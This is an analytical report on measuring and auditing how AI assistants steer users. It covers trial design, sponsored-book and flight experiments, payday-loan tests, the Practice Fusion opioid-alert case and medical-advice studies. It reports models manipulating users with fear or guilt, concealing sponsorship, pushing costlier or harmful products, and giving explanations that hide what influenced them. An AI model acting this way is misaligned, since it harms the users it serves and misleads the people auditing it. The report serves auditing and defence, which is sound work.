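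The cards were slanted too, so these numbers don't measure how far the model would move someone compared with a balanced account. Its effect might have been larger against neutral cards. The model could also answer questions and add new points, while the cards contained a fixed set of short arguments, so wording is only one possible explanation for the difference.

Differences between the cards may also explain part of the contrast between domains. The health cards looked like focus group reviews and persuaded more people than the financial analysts' opinions or search result summaries used in the other domains, so the model had less room to outperform them. Participants also found the health conversations more repetitive and the model less knowledgeable, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest could result from its safeguards on medical topics.

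Comparing the two versions of the model comes closer to testing the effect of presentation, because both argued for the same side in the same kind of conversation. In the policy studies, 30.3% of replies contained at least one manipulative cue when the model was told to use them, against 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. The cues included appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. Even so, the two versions didn't differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes.

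Outside policy, the two versions sometimes differed in effect. The manipulative version changed more minds in health and strengthened existing preferences more in finance. But Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, where they had validated the automated judge, so nobody knows how many cues the others contained. The model also improvised in both conditions, so the facts weren't held constant.

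People were less likely to move towards the model's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it blamed other groups or cast doubt on other sources of information. The appeals to guilt may not have caused the resistance, since a model might use them mainly on people who are already resisting.

The count of cues is approximate. The automated judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% of the time on a deliberately difficult set where two people labelled each reply. Experts and laypeople didn't agree well on the difficult cases either. Testers should therefore hesitate to call a system safe just because its replies contain few cues, especially since subtle framing wouldn't count as a cue.

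Trials with simulated people can also mislead. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing a role, the share of replies with cues rose to 64.5% with instructions and 22.3% with only a covert goal, both more than double the figures from real conversations. Results from real people in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that serves Indian customers shouldn't rely on a trial with British ones.

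### Summaries that change a review's tone

The studies above gave models medical questions or a side to argue, but a model can also slant an answer when its only task is to summarise. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) extended the earlier study of news and review summaries to more models, and found that the summary's tone differed from the source's in 26.42% of cases. It also added a small test of whether this difference in tone changes what people want to buy.

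According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of them, for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for those who read the originals. The university calls this 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which makes the summary readers about 62% more likely to say they would buy.

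That is a very large effect, but the researchers had chosen examples with extreme changes in tone, such as from negative to positive. Such changes are rare: in the first version of the study, Alessa and colleagues found that 1.4% to 2.2% of summaries of Amazon reviews turned a negative review into a positive one, depending on the model. Positive reviews became neutral more often, in 6.2% to 21.2% of cases, so a random sample of summaries might make people slightly less willing to buy. Because the purchase result comes from badly distorted summaries, it can't be multiplied by 26% to estimate the effect on ordinary shoppers.

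It also tests more than wording. A summary that turns a complaint into praise has probably dropped the complaint, so its readers know less about the product. And participants only said what they would buy, without spending any money.

The academic who oversaw the paper's peer review fairly called this part a pilot study. One reviewer of Alessa and colleagues' paper also raised a problem with the larger finding. Many texts contain both praise and criticism, but the method labels each one only as positive, negative or neutral. A text near the boundary between two labels could change label after a trivial edit, so some of the 26.42% may be changes that no reader would notice.

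### How many people a trial needs

Seventy people are enough to detect a large effect but not to measure it well. If they had been split evenly into two groups and each person had judged one product, the 95% interval for a difference between 84% and 52% would run from about 11 to 53 percentage points. Having each person judge several products adds information, but less than recruiting new people would.

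Now suppose a tester wants to know whether an assistant's wording sells extended warranties. 400 people read its usual answer and another 400 read a neutral version with the same facts. In the first group 52% choose the warranty, and in the second 40%. The difference is 12 points, and the 95% interval is

12 ± 1.96 × √(52 × 48 / 400 + 40 × 60 / 400) = 12 ± 6.9

or about 5 to 19 points. So the wording almost certainly moves people towards the warranty, though the effect could be modest or large. The result doesn't identify who was moved, or whether the warranty was a bad choice for them. For that the tester needs a reference answer, such as a calculation of which buyers would be better off without one.

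Smaller effects need far more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% standard, when about half of people choose the option, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 3.92 / d²

where d is the difference written as a fraction, so that 3 points is 0.03.

| True difference | People needed per wording |
|---|---|
| 12 points | 270 |
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 3 points | 4,400 |
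| 1 point | 39,000 |

If an assistant advises a million people, a 3-point effect would change about 30,000 decisions. A trial with 400 people per wording would detect an effect of that size only about one time in seven. A company could therefore run a small trial, find nothing and announce that its wording is neutral.

The remedy is to decide in advance how large a shift would be tolerable, and to call the wording neutral only if the whole confidence interval is within that limit. Suppose the limit is 3 points in either direction. In a trial with 4,400 people per wording, a difference of 0.5 points gives an interval from about −1.6 to 2.6, so the wording counts as neutral. With 400 people per wording, the same difference gives an interval from about −6 to 7, and the result should count as inconclusive.

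Several answers from one person provide less information than the same number from different people, because someone who trusts the AI once will probably trust it again. If each person gives m answers, and ρ is the correlation between them, the tester needs 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times as many answers. With six answers per person and a correlation of 0.2, the number doubles, so the 3-point trial would need 8,800 answers per wording, from nearly 1,500 people.

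Harmful flips are harder to study because they are uncommon. A trial would need about 1,600 responses for each version to show that a rewrite halves their rate from 2.8% to 1.4%, even if every response came from a different person. Cheng and colleagues had 939 responses for eight models, or about 117 per model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no harmful flips, but a model with a true rate of 2.5% would also have none in 117 responses about one time in 20.

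A test also needs a large sample of messages, not just of people. If 10,000 people read the same two descriptions of a warranty, the tester learns how those descriptions affect choices but very little about the assistant, which may phrase its next answer differently. Testing 50 of its answers with 200 readers each is usually better.

### Evidence from live use

People in a paid study know someone is watching them, and they rarely have much at stake. A company can avoid both problems by varying the wording for its own users. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* describes a nine-month experiment of this kind on a large car-sales website in Asia. Visitors saw either no summary of a car's reviews or one of six versions, which differed in framing and in how the site labelled their source. The cars cost about $62,000 on average, so buyers had good reason to read carefully. They also had to consult a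 dealer before buying, which let the researchers distinguish effects on interest from effects on sales.

Outsiders usually can't run trials like this, and some trials would be wrong for anyone to run. A website can reasonably test two fair summaries of a car, but it shouldn't randomly give cancer patients a description it expects to mislead them. For serious decisions, it is safer to compare the current wording with one the testers believe is better, and to stop early if either group is clearly doing worse.

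The alternative is to study past conversations. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude using an automated method designed to protect users' privacy. They looked for exchanges that could distort users' view of reality, lead them to value judgements that weren't really their own, or prompt them to act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for these effects, much as users of the flattering GPT-4o had liked its answers.

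Studies of chat transcripts cover real problems that experimenters would not have thought to invent. But they measure only the potential for harm, because a transcript normally ends before the user decides. A user who asks whether to leave her husband may follow the advice, ignore it or talk to a friend first. Even if she returns and reports that she left him, the transcript can't show what she would have done after a differently worded answer, or whether she had already decided and wanted support.

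Mild but consistent framing is also hard to detect in transcripts. An answer that describes surgery by its death rate looks normal, and a search for severe cases would miss it. Only by comparing thousands of answers could someone find that they usually describe surgery by its death rate and radiation by its survival rate. That comparison still wouldn't show that patients choose differently as a result, but it would give a tester two wordings to compare in a randomised trial.

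## Finding out where the steering comes from

A randomised trial can show that an assistant's wording increases sales of extended warranties without showing why the assistant uses that wording. The shop may have asked for it in the system prompt, or the model may have learned it from sales pages in its training text. The remedy depends on the cause, since deleting an instruction is much easier than retraining a model. The grade does too, because an instruction to push warranties is designed steering, whereas wording learned in training is usually an unintended error.

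### Changing one thing at a time

To find the cause, an investigator measures the lean, changes one suspected cause, and measures again, keeping the questions and everything else the same. Suppose a savings assistant answers 1,000 questions and recommends one bank's account in 70% of them, though that account is the right choice in only half. If deleting a sentence about the bank from the system prompt lowers the share to 53%, that sentence caused most of the lean.

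Answers vary from run to run, and any edit to a prompt can change them slightly. The investigator should also run the original prompt twice and try a rewording that keeps its meaning. If the answers vary as much across those runs as they did after the deletion, the deletion hasn't identified a cause.

| Change | If the lean follows the change | If the lean stays |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the suspect sentence from the system prompt | The instruction contributes to the lean | Look at the model, the documents and the questions |
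| Put a rival's name in place of the sponsor's | The assistant now favours the rival, so the sponsorship matters | The model or the documents favour the original brand |
| Supply a balanced set of documents | The search results contribute to the lean | The lean doesn't depend on those documents |
| Reverse the preference that the user's question hints at | The assistant gives way to users | The lean doesn't depend on the hint |
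| Run another model version with the same prompt and documents | Something in one version's training contributes | Both versions share the habit, or the cause lies outside the model |

Two causes can also work together. Suppose the savings assistant searches for documents, and the bank's own web pages are among them. The investigator tries all four combinations and finds these shares of recommendations for the bank:

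| | Bank's pages included | Bank's pages removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the system prompt | 70% | 52% |
| Sentence deleted | 53% | 50% |

Either change alone removes nearly all of the lean. An investigator who tried only one would blame whichever they happened to try, although the lean needs both the instruction to favour the bank and the bank's pages to draw on. (With 1,000 questions per combination, a difference of less than about 4 points could be chance.)

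Outsiders usually can't edit a company's system prompt, but they can vary the user's wording, ask the same questions before and after a sponsorship deal begins, or compare the free version with an ad-free one if the company offers both. A before-and-after comparison is weak if the company changed something else at about the same time, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update.

### Sponsors chosen at random

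Researchers who build their own assistant can fully control the cause of any steering. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American eBook readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. They used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235B, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek V3.2.

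A computer randomly chose one in five of the displayed books to treat as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better, cheaper or more famous than the others on average, and people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. A rate well above that has to come from the promotion. Real sponsorship rarely allows this inference, because companies with good products may also be the ones that can afford to advertise.

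There were five versions. The search page and the simplest chatbot put sponsored books first but described them neutrally. Another chatbot also had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. A fourth version kept the persuasion but added a warning and "Sponsored" labels. In the fifth, the model had instructions to hide what it was doing.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
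|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

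The second and third rows have the same chat window and book order and differ only in the instruction to persuade, which raised sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points. Moving from search to chat without that instruction added only 4.4 points, which could be chance, so the conversation itself wasn't the main cause. The choice of model wasn't either, since the five models didn't differ significantly.

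The persuasion relied little on outright falsehood. Salvi and colleagues found that demonstrably false praise was only 3 points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. Caveats and discouraging remarks were 55 points more common for the unsponsored books, and flat, minimal descriptions were 42 points more common. Of all the tactics, including every form of praise, these two had the strongest statistical links with people choosing a sponsored book. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so the links don't prove which tactic worked, but they suggest that testers should read what an assistant writes about the alternatives as closely as what it writes about the sponsor's product.

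It is less clear that the persuasion left people worse off. At the end, participants could keep their book or take $1, and between 30% and 39% kept the book in every version. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models created genuine conviction. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a small test, since most people preferred the dollar in every version and the comparison can't rule out differences of several percentage points.

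Participants then learned which books were sponsored and could choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion version, compared with 1.2 points after search. This means a net one in seven, roughly, of those who had kept a book after persuasion changed their minds. Their second choices are a useful behavioural measure of whether users would object, although the explanation they read described the study as being about manipulation, which may itself have put some people off.

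The models had explicit instructions to persuade, so the 61.2% figure measures what such instructions can achieve, not how often shopping assistants in use behave this way. The study also covered a single session and cheap books, and people might be more careful with a pension. On the other hand, a real advertiser could match products to people's tastes instead of promoting them at random.

### Complaints and labels

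User complaints are a poor measure of steering. Concealed persuasion nearly doubled sponsored choices, but only 14.6% of participants exposed to it reported bias, compared with 11.7% of those who used the search page, where promotion had no clear effect on choices. A company that monitored complaints would see almost no difference between the two. The researchers also asked everyone directly about bias, and fewer people would probably mention it unprompted.

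Individual complaints can still be good leads. When participants noticed bias in the ordinary persuasion version, about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. An investigator could use such reports to decide which products to test, but shouldn't treat a lack of reports as evidence of neutrality.

Salvi and colleagues found no significant reduction in sponsored choices from labels, but their interval for the effect runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so labels may well help somewhat. They also ran the labelled and concealed versions about two weeks after the others, with newly recruited participants, which makes the comparison a little less secure. Still, labels left most of the effect in place, since even the low end of the estimate for the labelled version, 50.6%, is far above the 26.8% for neutral chat.

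One explanation is that a label identifies the product as sponsored without revealing that the surrounding advice is slanted. The models kept using the same tactics when labels were present, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in an earlier experiment with 179 people, using a chatbot built to work personalised ads into its answers. Even with a disclosure on the page, 49% of participants noticed no ads. People rated answers with undisclosed ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads, yet found the practice manipulative once they knew about it.

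Labels are still useful because cases under consumer law often depend on whether a company disclosed a payment. But to show that its assistant has stopped steering people, a company has to compare what they choose with and without the promotion, not just point to a label.

### A dearer flight and a gentler instruction

Few companies would write "persuade people to buy this" in a system prompt, so it matters how models respond to milder instructions. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking website. One version of the system prompt asked the model to "prioritize displaying flights" from three randomly chosen airlines. The customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model could recommend either a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 or a similar unsponsored one at $500 to $699.

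All but five of the models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. Two rewordings of the instruction made no significant difference, so the results don't depend on one particular wording.

The flight recommendation was one of seven conflicts between the user's interests and the company's. Wu and colleagues derived them from American advertising law and Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, such as being truthful and relevant.

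| Conflict | What favours the company | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal products, and the sponsor's costs more | Recommending the dearer one | 18 of 23 models did so more than half the time |
| The user asks to buy from a rival | Interrupting with the sponsor's offer | Every model did so at least sometimes |
| The user compares both products | Lies or flattering language | No false flight details, but Grok 4.1 Fast favoured the sponsor's flight in about 95% of its descriptions |
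| Sponsorship might put the user off | Leaving it out | 65% of answers that raised the sponsor's offer, on average |
| The sponsor's product has a drawback | Hiding it | 21% of those answers left out the price, on average |
| The assistant can do the task itself | Recommending a paid service | All models solved the maths problem, but some also advertised a study service |
| The sponsor's service is likely to harm the user | Recommending it anyway | Nine of ten models recommended payday lenders at least 60% of the time |

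The payday loan test is the most worrying. A user asks what to do because they can't afford rent, car repairs or a brother's insulin, or because they have just gambled away their savings. Under the system prompt, the model should promote two payday lenders only when it believes this "is necessary for the user's benefit". Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended them, while GPT-5 Mini did so 100% of the time in one setting. Someone who needs to buy insulin today might reasonably want to hear about every source of cash, but it's hard to see how a high-cost loan benefits the gambler.

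Wu and colleagues dispute the objection that the models were only following instructions, as a business customer would want. They argue that the prompts encouraged the sponsored choice without requiring it, and that models with the same prompt behaved very differently. Their argument is strongest for payday loans, where the prompt included an instruction to put the user's benefit first. It's weaker for flights, because "prioritize" is close to an order. In either case, the company that wrote the prompt is responsible for the result, but how much harm the prompt does depends on the model.

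Adding a second instruction to protect customers doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to act only in the customer's best interests, it generally recommended the sponsored flight more often than before. Deleting the sponsorship instruction is safer than adding another to counter it, and the system needs to be tested again after any change.

### Users who seem rich or poor

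On average, the models recommended the more expensive flight 64.1% of the time to users who seemed well off, such as a neurosurgeon, and 48.6% of the time to those who seemed poorer, such as a warehouse worker. Wu and colleagues report a few inconsistent figures for individual models. For example, they give Gemini 3 Pro's rate for poorer users as 27% in one place and 0% in another. The average is therefore safer to rely on than any single model's result.

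This comparison also changed two things at once, the user's income and the reason for the trip. The wealthier users wanted to travel for a retreat, a concert or a holiday, while the poorer ones were dealing with a landlord, a sick relative or some other emergency. A model might choose a different flight because of the reason for the trip rather than the user's income.

A follow-up experiment separates the two by stating how much money the user has. Wu and colleagues describe a model's choice with a logistic equation:

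log-odds of recommending the dearer flight = α + β × (cheaper price − dearer price) / user's wealth + γ × commission rate × dearer price

α is the model's basic tendency to favour the sponsor. The β term gives the extra cost more weight when the user has less money, and γ measures how strongly the model responds to the website's commission. Both terms are rescaled before the equation is fitted, so that β and γ are comparable. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but they responded much less consistently to the commission.

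*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when repeating this test on GPT-3.5. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased sponsored recommendations from 10–15% to 88–93%. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed them by at most 7 percentage points. An investigator who varied only the commission might conclude that sponsorship had no influence and miss the effect of the instruction to favour the sponsor.

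Richer users haven't agreed to be treated worse, even if $700 matters less to a surgeon. They also aren't always the ones treated worse. When users asked to book a rival's flight, Llama 4 Maverick with step-by-step reasoning offered the sponsor's alternative to 53% of the poorer users and 31% of the richer ones. A test that reports only an average for all users could miss differences in either direction.

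### Repeating the experiment on twelve models

Maier and colleagues repeated the main experiments on ten openly available models, along with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Their first attempt produced badly wrong numbers because of three faults in their own software, none of which the original paper's description would have prevented:

- They gave the model that judged the answers too little room to write. It used up its allowance on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7% when it should have been around 65%.
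- Some models put their answers in a field meant for reasoning, so the software saved blank replies.
- The judge could read the tested model's private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors. It counted this as telling the user, and the rate of concealed sponsorship came out at 3% instead of about 96%.

All three faults made the models look better than they were. A company that tests its own assistant could make the same mistakes innocently and publish a reassuring result. Even the corrected results depended on which judge scored them. For the same 1,000 replies from the open models, three judges put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. They disagreed even more about whether an answer had disclosed the sponsorship, so the figures for concealment are among the least certain.

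With the strictest judge, the open models recommended the more expensive flight 46.9% of the time and the two OpenAI models 53.0%. All ten open models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off, though the difference was clear for only three. These results support the original study's main findings. The closest numerical match that Maier and colleagues report is less convincing. They compare an intercept of 0.81 for GPT-3.5 with 0.86 in the original, but the original figure appears to be a probability, while 0.81 is on the log-odds scale and corresponds to about 69%.

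They also tried adding short requests to the user's message. The most effective one asked for a neutral table of every flight and then the cheapest acceptable option. It cut sponsored recommendations to 1.0% for the open models and to zero for the OpenAI models. In 1,000 matched pairs of answers from the open models, 465 pairs had a sponsored recommendation only in the answer without the request, and 6 had one only in the answer with it.

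This trick is useful for travellers, but it doesn't identify the cause of the lean, because the request changes both the layout and the rule for choosing. A model asked for the cheapest flight would be expected to recommend the cheapest flight. A request only to disregard any system instruction to favour sponsored airlines is more informative for an investigator. It reduced the rate to 3.7% for the open models and 1.5% for the OpenAI ones. That is good evidence that the instruction caused most of the lean, though mentioning sponsorship may also have made the models less likely to recommend the sponsor's flight.

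Users can't always rely on such requests, because they have to know that they need to make one. The test also gave the model both flights. If a company's search tool returned only sponsored flights, a neutral table would still leave out the cheaper option.

Harmful products are the main exception. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted payday lending in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues didn't try their requests in this test. They argue that someone in financial distress is in no position to compare offers, and that safety training is the only control left. The second claim goes too far, since a company can refuse payday lenders as sponsors. But Claude Opus 4.5's near-zero rate in the original study suggests that a model can learn to decline.

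The count of harmful answers is also rough. The software searched for the lenders' names and for phrases such as "payday loan", so an answer that warned against payday loans would count as promoting them. Maier and colleagues checked 30 replies across these tests and estimated that the rate of such errors was below 2%. Thirty replies are too few to support that estimate, because even if none of them contained an error, the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

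### Advertising in deployed assistants

AI products already carry real advertising, although the researchers invented the sponsors in these experiments. According to Maier and colleagues, Google extended ads to AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December 2025. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue from them within six weeks. Salvi and colleagues note that companies had earlier described advertising in chat as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". Tang and colleagues report that Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's Poe were already using people's chat history to personalise ads in 2024.

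These are researchers' accounts of what the companies announced, and they stop in early 2026. They establish that ads appear in or around AI answers, but not that an advertiser can change what an answer recommends. An ad in a separate box resembles the sponsored links that people already know. The experiments tested promotion inside the advice itself, and none shows that ChatGPT or AI Overviews does this. The 50% figure for GPT-5.1 describes the model with an invented prompt for a travel website, so it doesn't measure ChatGPT.

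A tester can check a company's promise that ads don't affect its answers by asking the same questions with ads on, with ads off, and then with a different advertiser, to see whether the recommendations change. Without the company's help, the tester will find it hard to be sure that nothing else changed at the same time.

### Why the model's explanation isn't enough

If a user asks an assistant why it recommended something, the explanation comes from the same model under the same instructions, so whatever slanted the recommendation can slant the explanation too. In the concealed version of the book experiment, a frank answer would have violated the model's instructions. Models also omit sponsorship without being told to. Wu and colleagues found that they did so in about 65% of the answers that mentioned a sponsor's offer.

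Even a model that isn't concealing anything may be unable to identify the cause of its steering. It can't search its training data for the reviews that taught it to prefer a brand, so it can only offer a plausible story. In the audit by Blandfort and colleagues, for example, the models' explanations often denied the influence of a cue that had changed their choices.

A confession is weak evidence for similar reasons. A user who asks "Were you paid to say that?" is suggesting an answer, and a sycophantic model may agree. An investigator can still use the explanation as a lead. If the assistant mentions a partner bank, the investigator can remove the bank from the prompt and see whether the answers change. Logs of the model's step-by-step reasoning can provide better leads, though they need the same check. In the replication, some logs included sponsors' names that were missing from the answers.

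### Which records to request

Salvi and colleagues point out that auditing these systems is difficult without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. An investigator with legal powers, or a company examining its own product, should ask for:

- every version of the system prompt, with dates and the names of those who approved it
- contracts with sponsors, including commission rates and any promises about ranking or wording
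- the documents the assistant retrieved for each answer, their order, and the rules that ranked them
- the exact model version behind each answer, because a product name can cover several
- the goals and ratings used in training, and the instructions given to human raters
- complete logs of a random sample of conversations, with personal details removed
- the results of internal tests, the software that scored them, and a list of who received them

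With the prompts, documents and model versions, an investigator can rebuild the assistant as it was and change one part at a time. If the company has kept only the product name, even a careful replication can leave the investigator guessing. Maier and colleagues got a lower rate for GPT-4o than they expected from the original study and suspected that OpenAI had updated the model, but couldn't test this.

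Contracts and internal messages are evidence of what people intended and knew. If a lean disappears when the investigator deletes one sentence from the prompt, that sentence might have come from a deliberate sales plan or from careless drafting, and the AI's answers would look the same either way. Internal test results are especially useful because they can show when managers learned of the lean, and the dated prompts show whether anyone then tried to remove it.

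## Detecting steering in healthcare

In one American case, records like these are public. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for keeping patients' records and charged drug companies for creating alerts that appear on screen while a doctor is seeing a patient. In 2020 it admitted taking an illegal kickback for alerts meant to increase opioid prescriptions. As part of the settlement, the U.S. Department of Justice made it publish more than 400 internal documents.

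The rule-based software displayed fixed text when a patient's record met fixed conditions, and no language model wrote or selected any of it. The case is therefore not evidence of how often AI assistants steer people, but it does show how a sponsor can influence medical decisions through software, and how much of that influence an outsider could detect.

### The opioid alerts

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, calls the drug company "Pharma Co. X". The department's *Information* charging Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, identifies Purdue as the company that paid.

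Purdue was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses as the public learned about the dangers of opioids. Purdue and Practice Fusion had discussed software to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse. They dropped that idea and developed alerts to sell more extended-release opioids, which act for longer than ordinary ones and carry a greater risk of overdose and death. Practice Fusion calculated that the alerts would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra revenue. Under a contract that took effect in March 2016, Purdue agreed to pay $959,700.

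The alerts went live that July. One encouraged doctors to record a pain score. Another suggested a longer questionnaire for patients with chronic pain or repeated scores of at least four out of ten. The last prompted doctors to make a follow-up plan and offered a menu of treatments, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and opioids. Purdue's marketers had asked for extended-release opioids to appear as an option, and the menu included them in brackets.

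By the end of November 2016, the alerts had appeared during 21 million visits to 97,000 healthcare providers. They had appeared about 230 million times when they ended in the spring of 2019.

Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*. Just over $26 million was a criminal fine and forfeited proceeds. The rest settled civil claims, including claims, which the company didn't admit, about 13 other sponsored alerts. Prosecutors charged the company with two felonies but deferred the prosecution on conditions, including that an independent body approve any future sponsored alert.

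### What an outsider could have seen

A tester with access to the software could have entered invented patients and compared the alerts with published guidance. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the main guideline on opioids for chronic pain in March 2016, and staff at both companies had it while they were designing the alerts. They took part of the treatment menu from an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* but left out the article's advice on preventing misuse.

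| What the alerts did | What the guidance said | Favours extended-release opioids? |
|---|---|---|
| Offered them to patients who had never taken opioids | Start with immediate-release opioids (CDC) | Yes |
| Offered them for pain that wasn't severe | Reserve them for severe, continuous pain (CDC) | Yes |
| Listed them on an equal footing with other treatments | Prefer non-opioid treatments for chronic pain (CDC) | Yes |
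| Didn't prompt doctors to screen for addiction | Screen for substance-use disorder (journal article) | Yes |
| Asked for a plan only if pain was chronic or repeatedly high | Make a plan whenever an assessment finds pain (federal quality measure) | No, it meant fewer prompts |

Four of these five departures favour the sponsor's type of drug. This pattern is worth investigating, but five design choices are too few for a statistical test, and they aren't independent of each other. The guidance is also open to argument. *Practice Fusion Settlement Highlights Government's Increasing Focus on Health Information Technology Certification*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the government discounted research that the two companies had cited when they designed the alerts.

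A check for false statements or favoured brands would have found nothing, because opioids are a treatment for pain and the menu named no product. The menu didn't need to name Purdue's products, because Purdue had told Practice Fusion that it had 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids.

Prescribing data would have helped, but simply comparing providers who received the alerts with those who didn't provides weak evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate. However, doctors who treat more patients in pain would trigger more alerts and prescribe more opioids even if the alerts had no effect.

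### What only internal records could show

In May 2016 a Practice Fusion employee wrote in an email that Purdue kept returning to "Rx lift", meaning more prescriptions, as the main aim of the programme. The emails rule out carelessness as the explanation for the alerts, but from the outside, the alerts could have been the work of designers who listed every treatment they could think of.

The official paperwork was misleading. Under the contract, the project would follow national guidelines and wouldn't encourage the use of Purdue's own products. But a manager at Practice Fusion wrote that the goal was "to sell it as a study", and a colleague told staff to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person. When a Purdue lawyer expressed reservations in December 2016 and considered pausing the alerts, Practice Fusion sent her material to review that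 didn't explain the alerts' commercial purpose. An investigator with only the contract and the review file might have cleared both companies.

Practice Fusion also told Purdue that pain had fallen in only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids, the worst result of any treatment it analysed. Those patients may have had the pain that was hardest to treat, so the figure doesn't prove that the drugs were inferior, but it didn't justify continuing to promote them.

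These records show that the alerts were designed steering, the most serious of the four grades. Without them, a tester could have shown at most that the alerts systematically departed from guidelines. Relying on a company to volunteer such records is unwise. The U.S. Department of Justice says Practice Fusion didn't identify and disclose the conduct even after prosecutors had formally requested documents about the drug company.

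### Members of the public using an assistant

Researchers studying language models in healthcare have mostly examined whether the models' advice is accurate and whether people trust it too much, not whether it steers them.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to judge as if they were at home. Participants chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which for most meant a search engine or their own knowledge. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

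When the models received the full scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They were no better at choosing an action than people without a chatbot, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

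Much of the problem lay in the conversations. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, users began by giving only part of the necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. The models gave an average of 2.2 suggestions, only about a third of which were correct, and users had trouble picking the right one. This is close to the opposite of over-reliance, since many users received good advice and didn't use it.

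Some of the models' own mistakes looked random. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o or one of the other models, which advised one person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues found that chatbot users chose too little care overall, but so did the control group. A test of steering needs this comparison, because without it the users would have seemed to be influenced by overly relaxed advice. GPT-4o's users tended to choose slightly more urgent care than the control group (p = 0.023), but the difference is not significant after the usual correction for comparing three models. The study provides good evidence of error and poor communication, but no clear evidence of steering.

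The models date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. Bean and colleagues point out that it's unclear whether better models would lead users to better decisions. Tests with simulated patients didn't resolve this, because the simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time, much more often than real people, and their scores were only weakly related to real people's scores on the same scenarios.

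### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

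Three assessors who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning. Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted gap for listing the right diagnosis first was 18.3 points. These averages include the three cases with sound advice, so if the errors didn't lower scores in those cases, the drop in the other three was about twice as large. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

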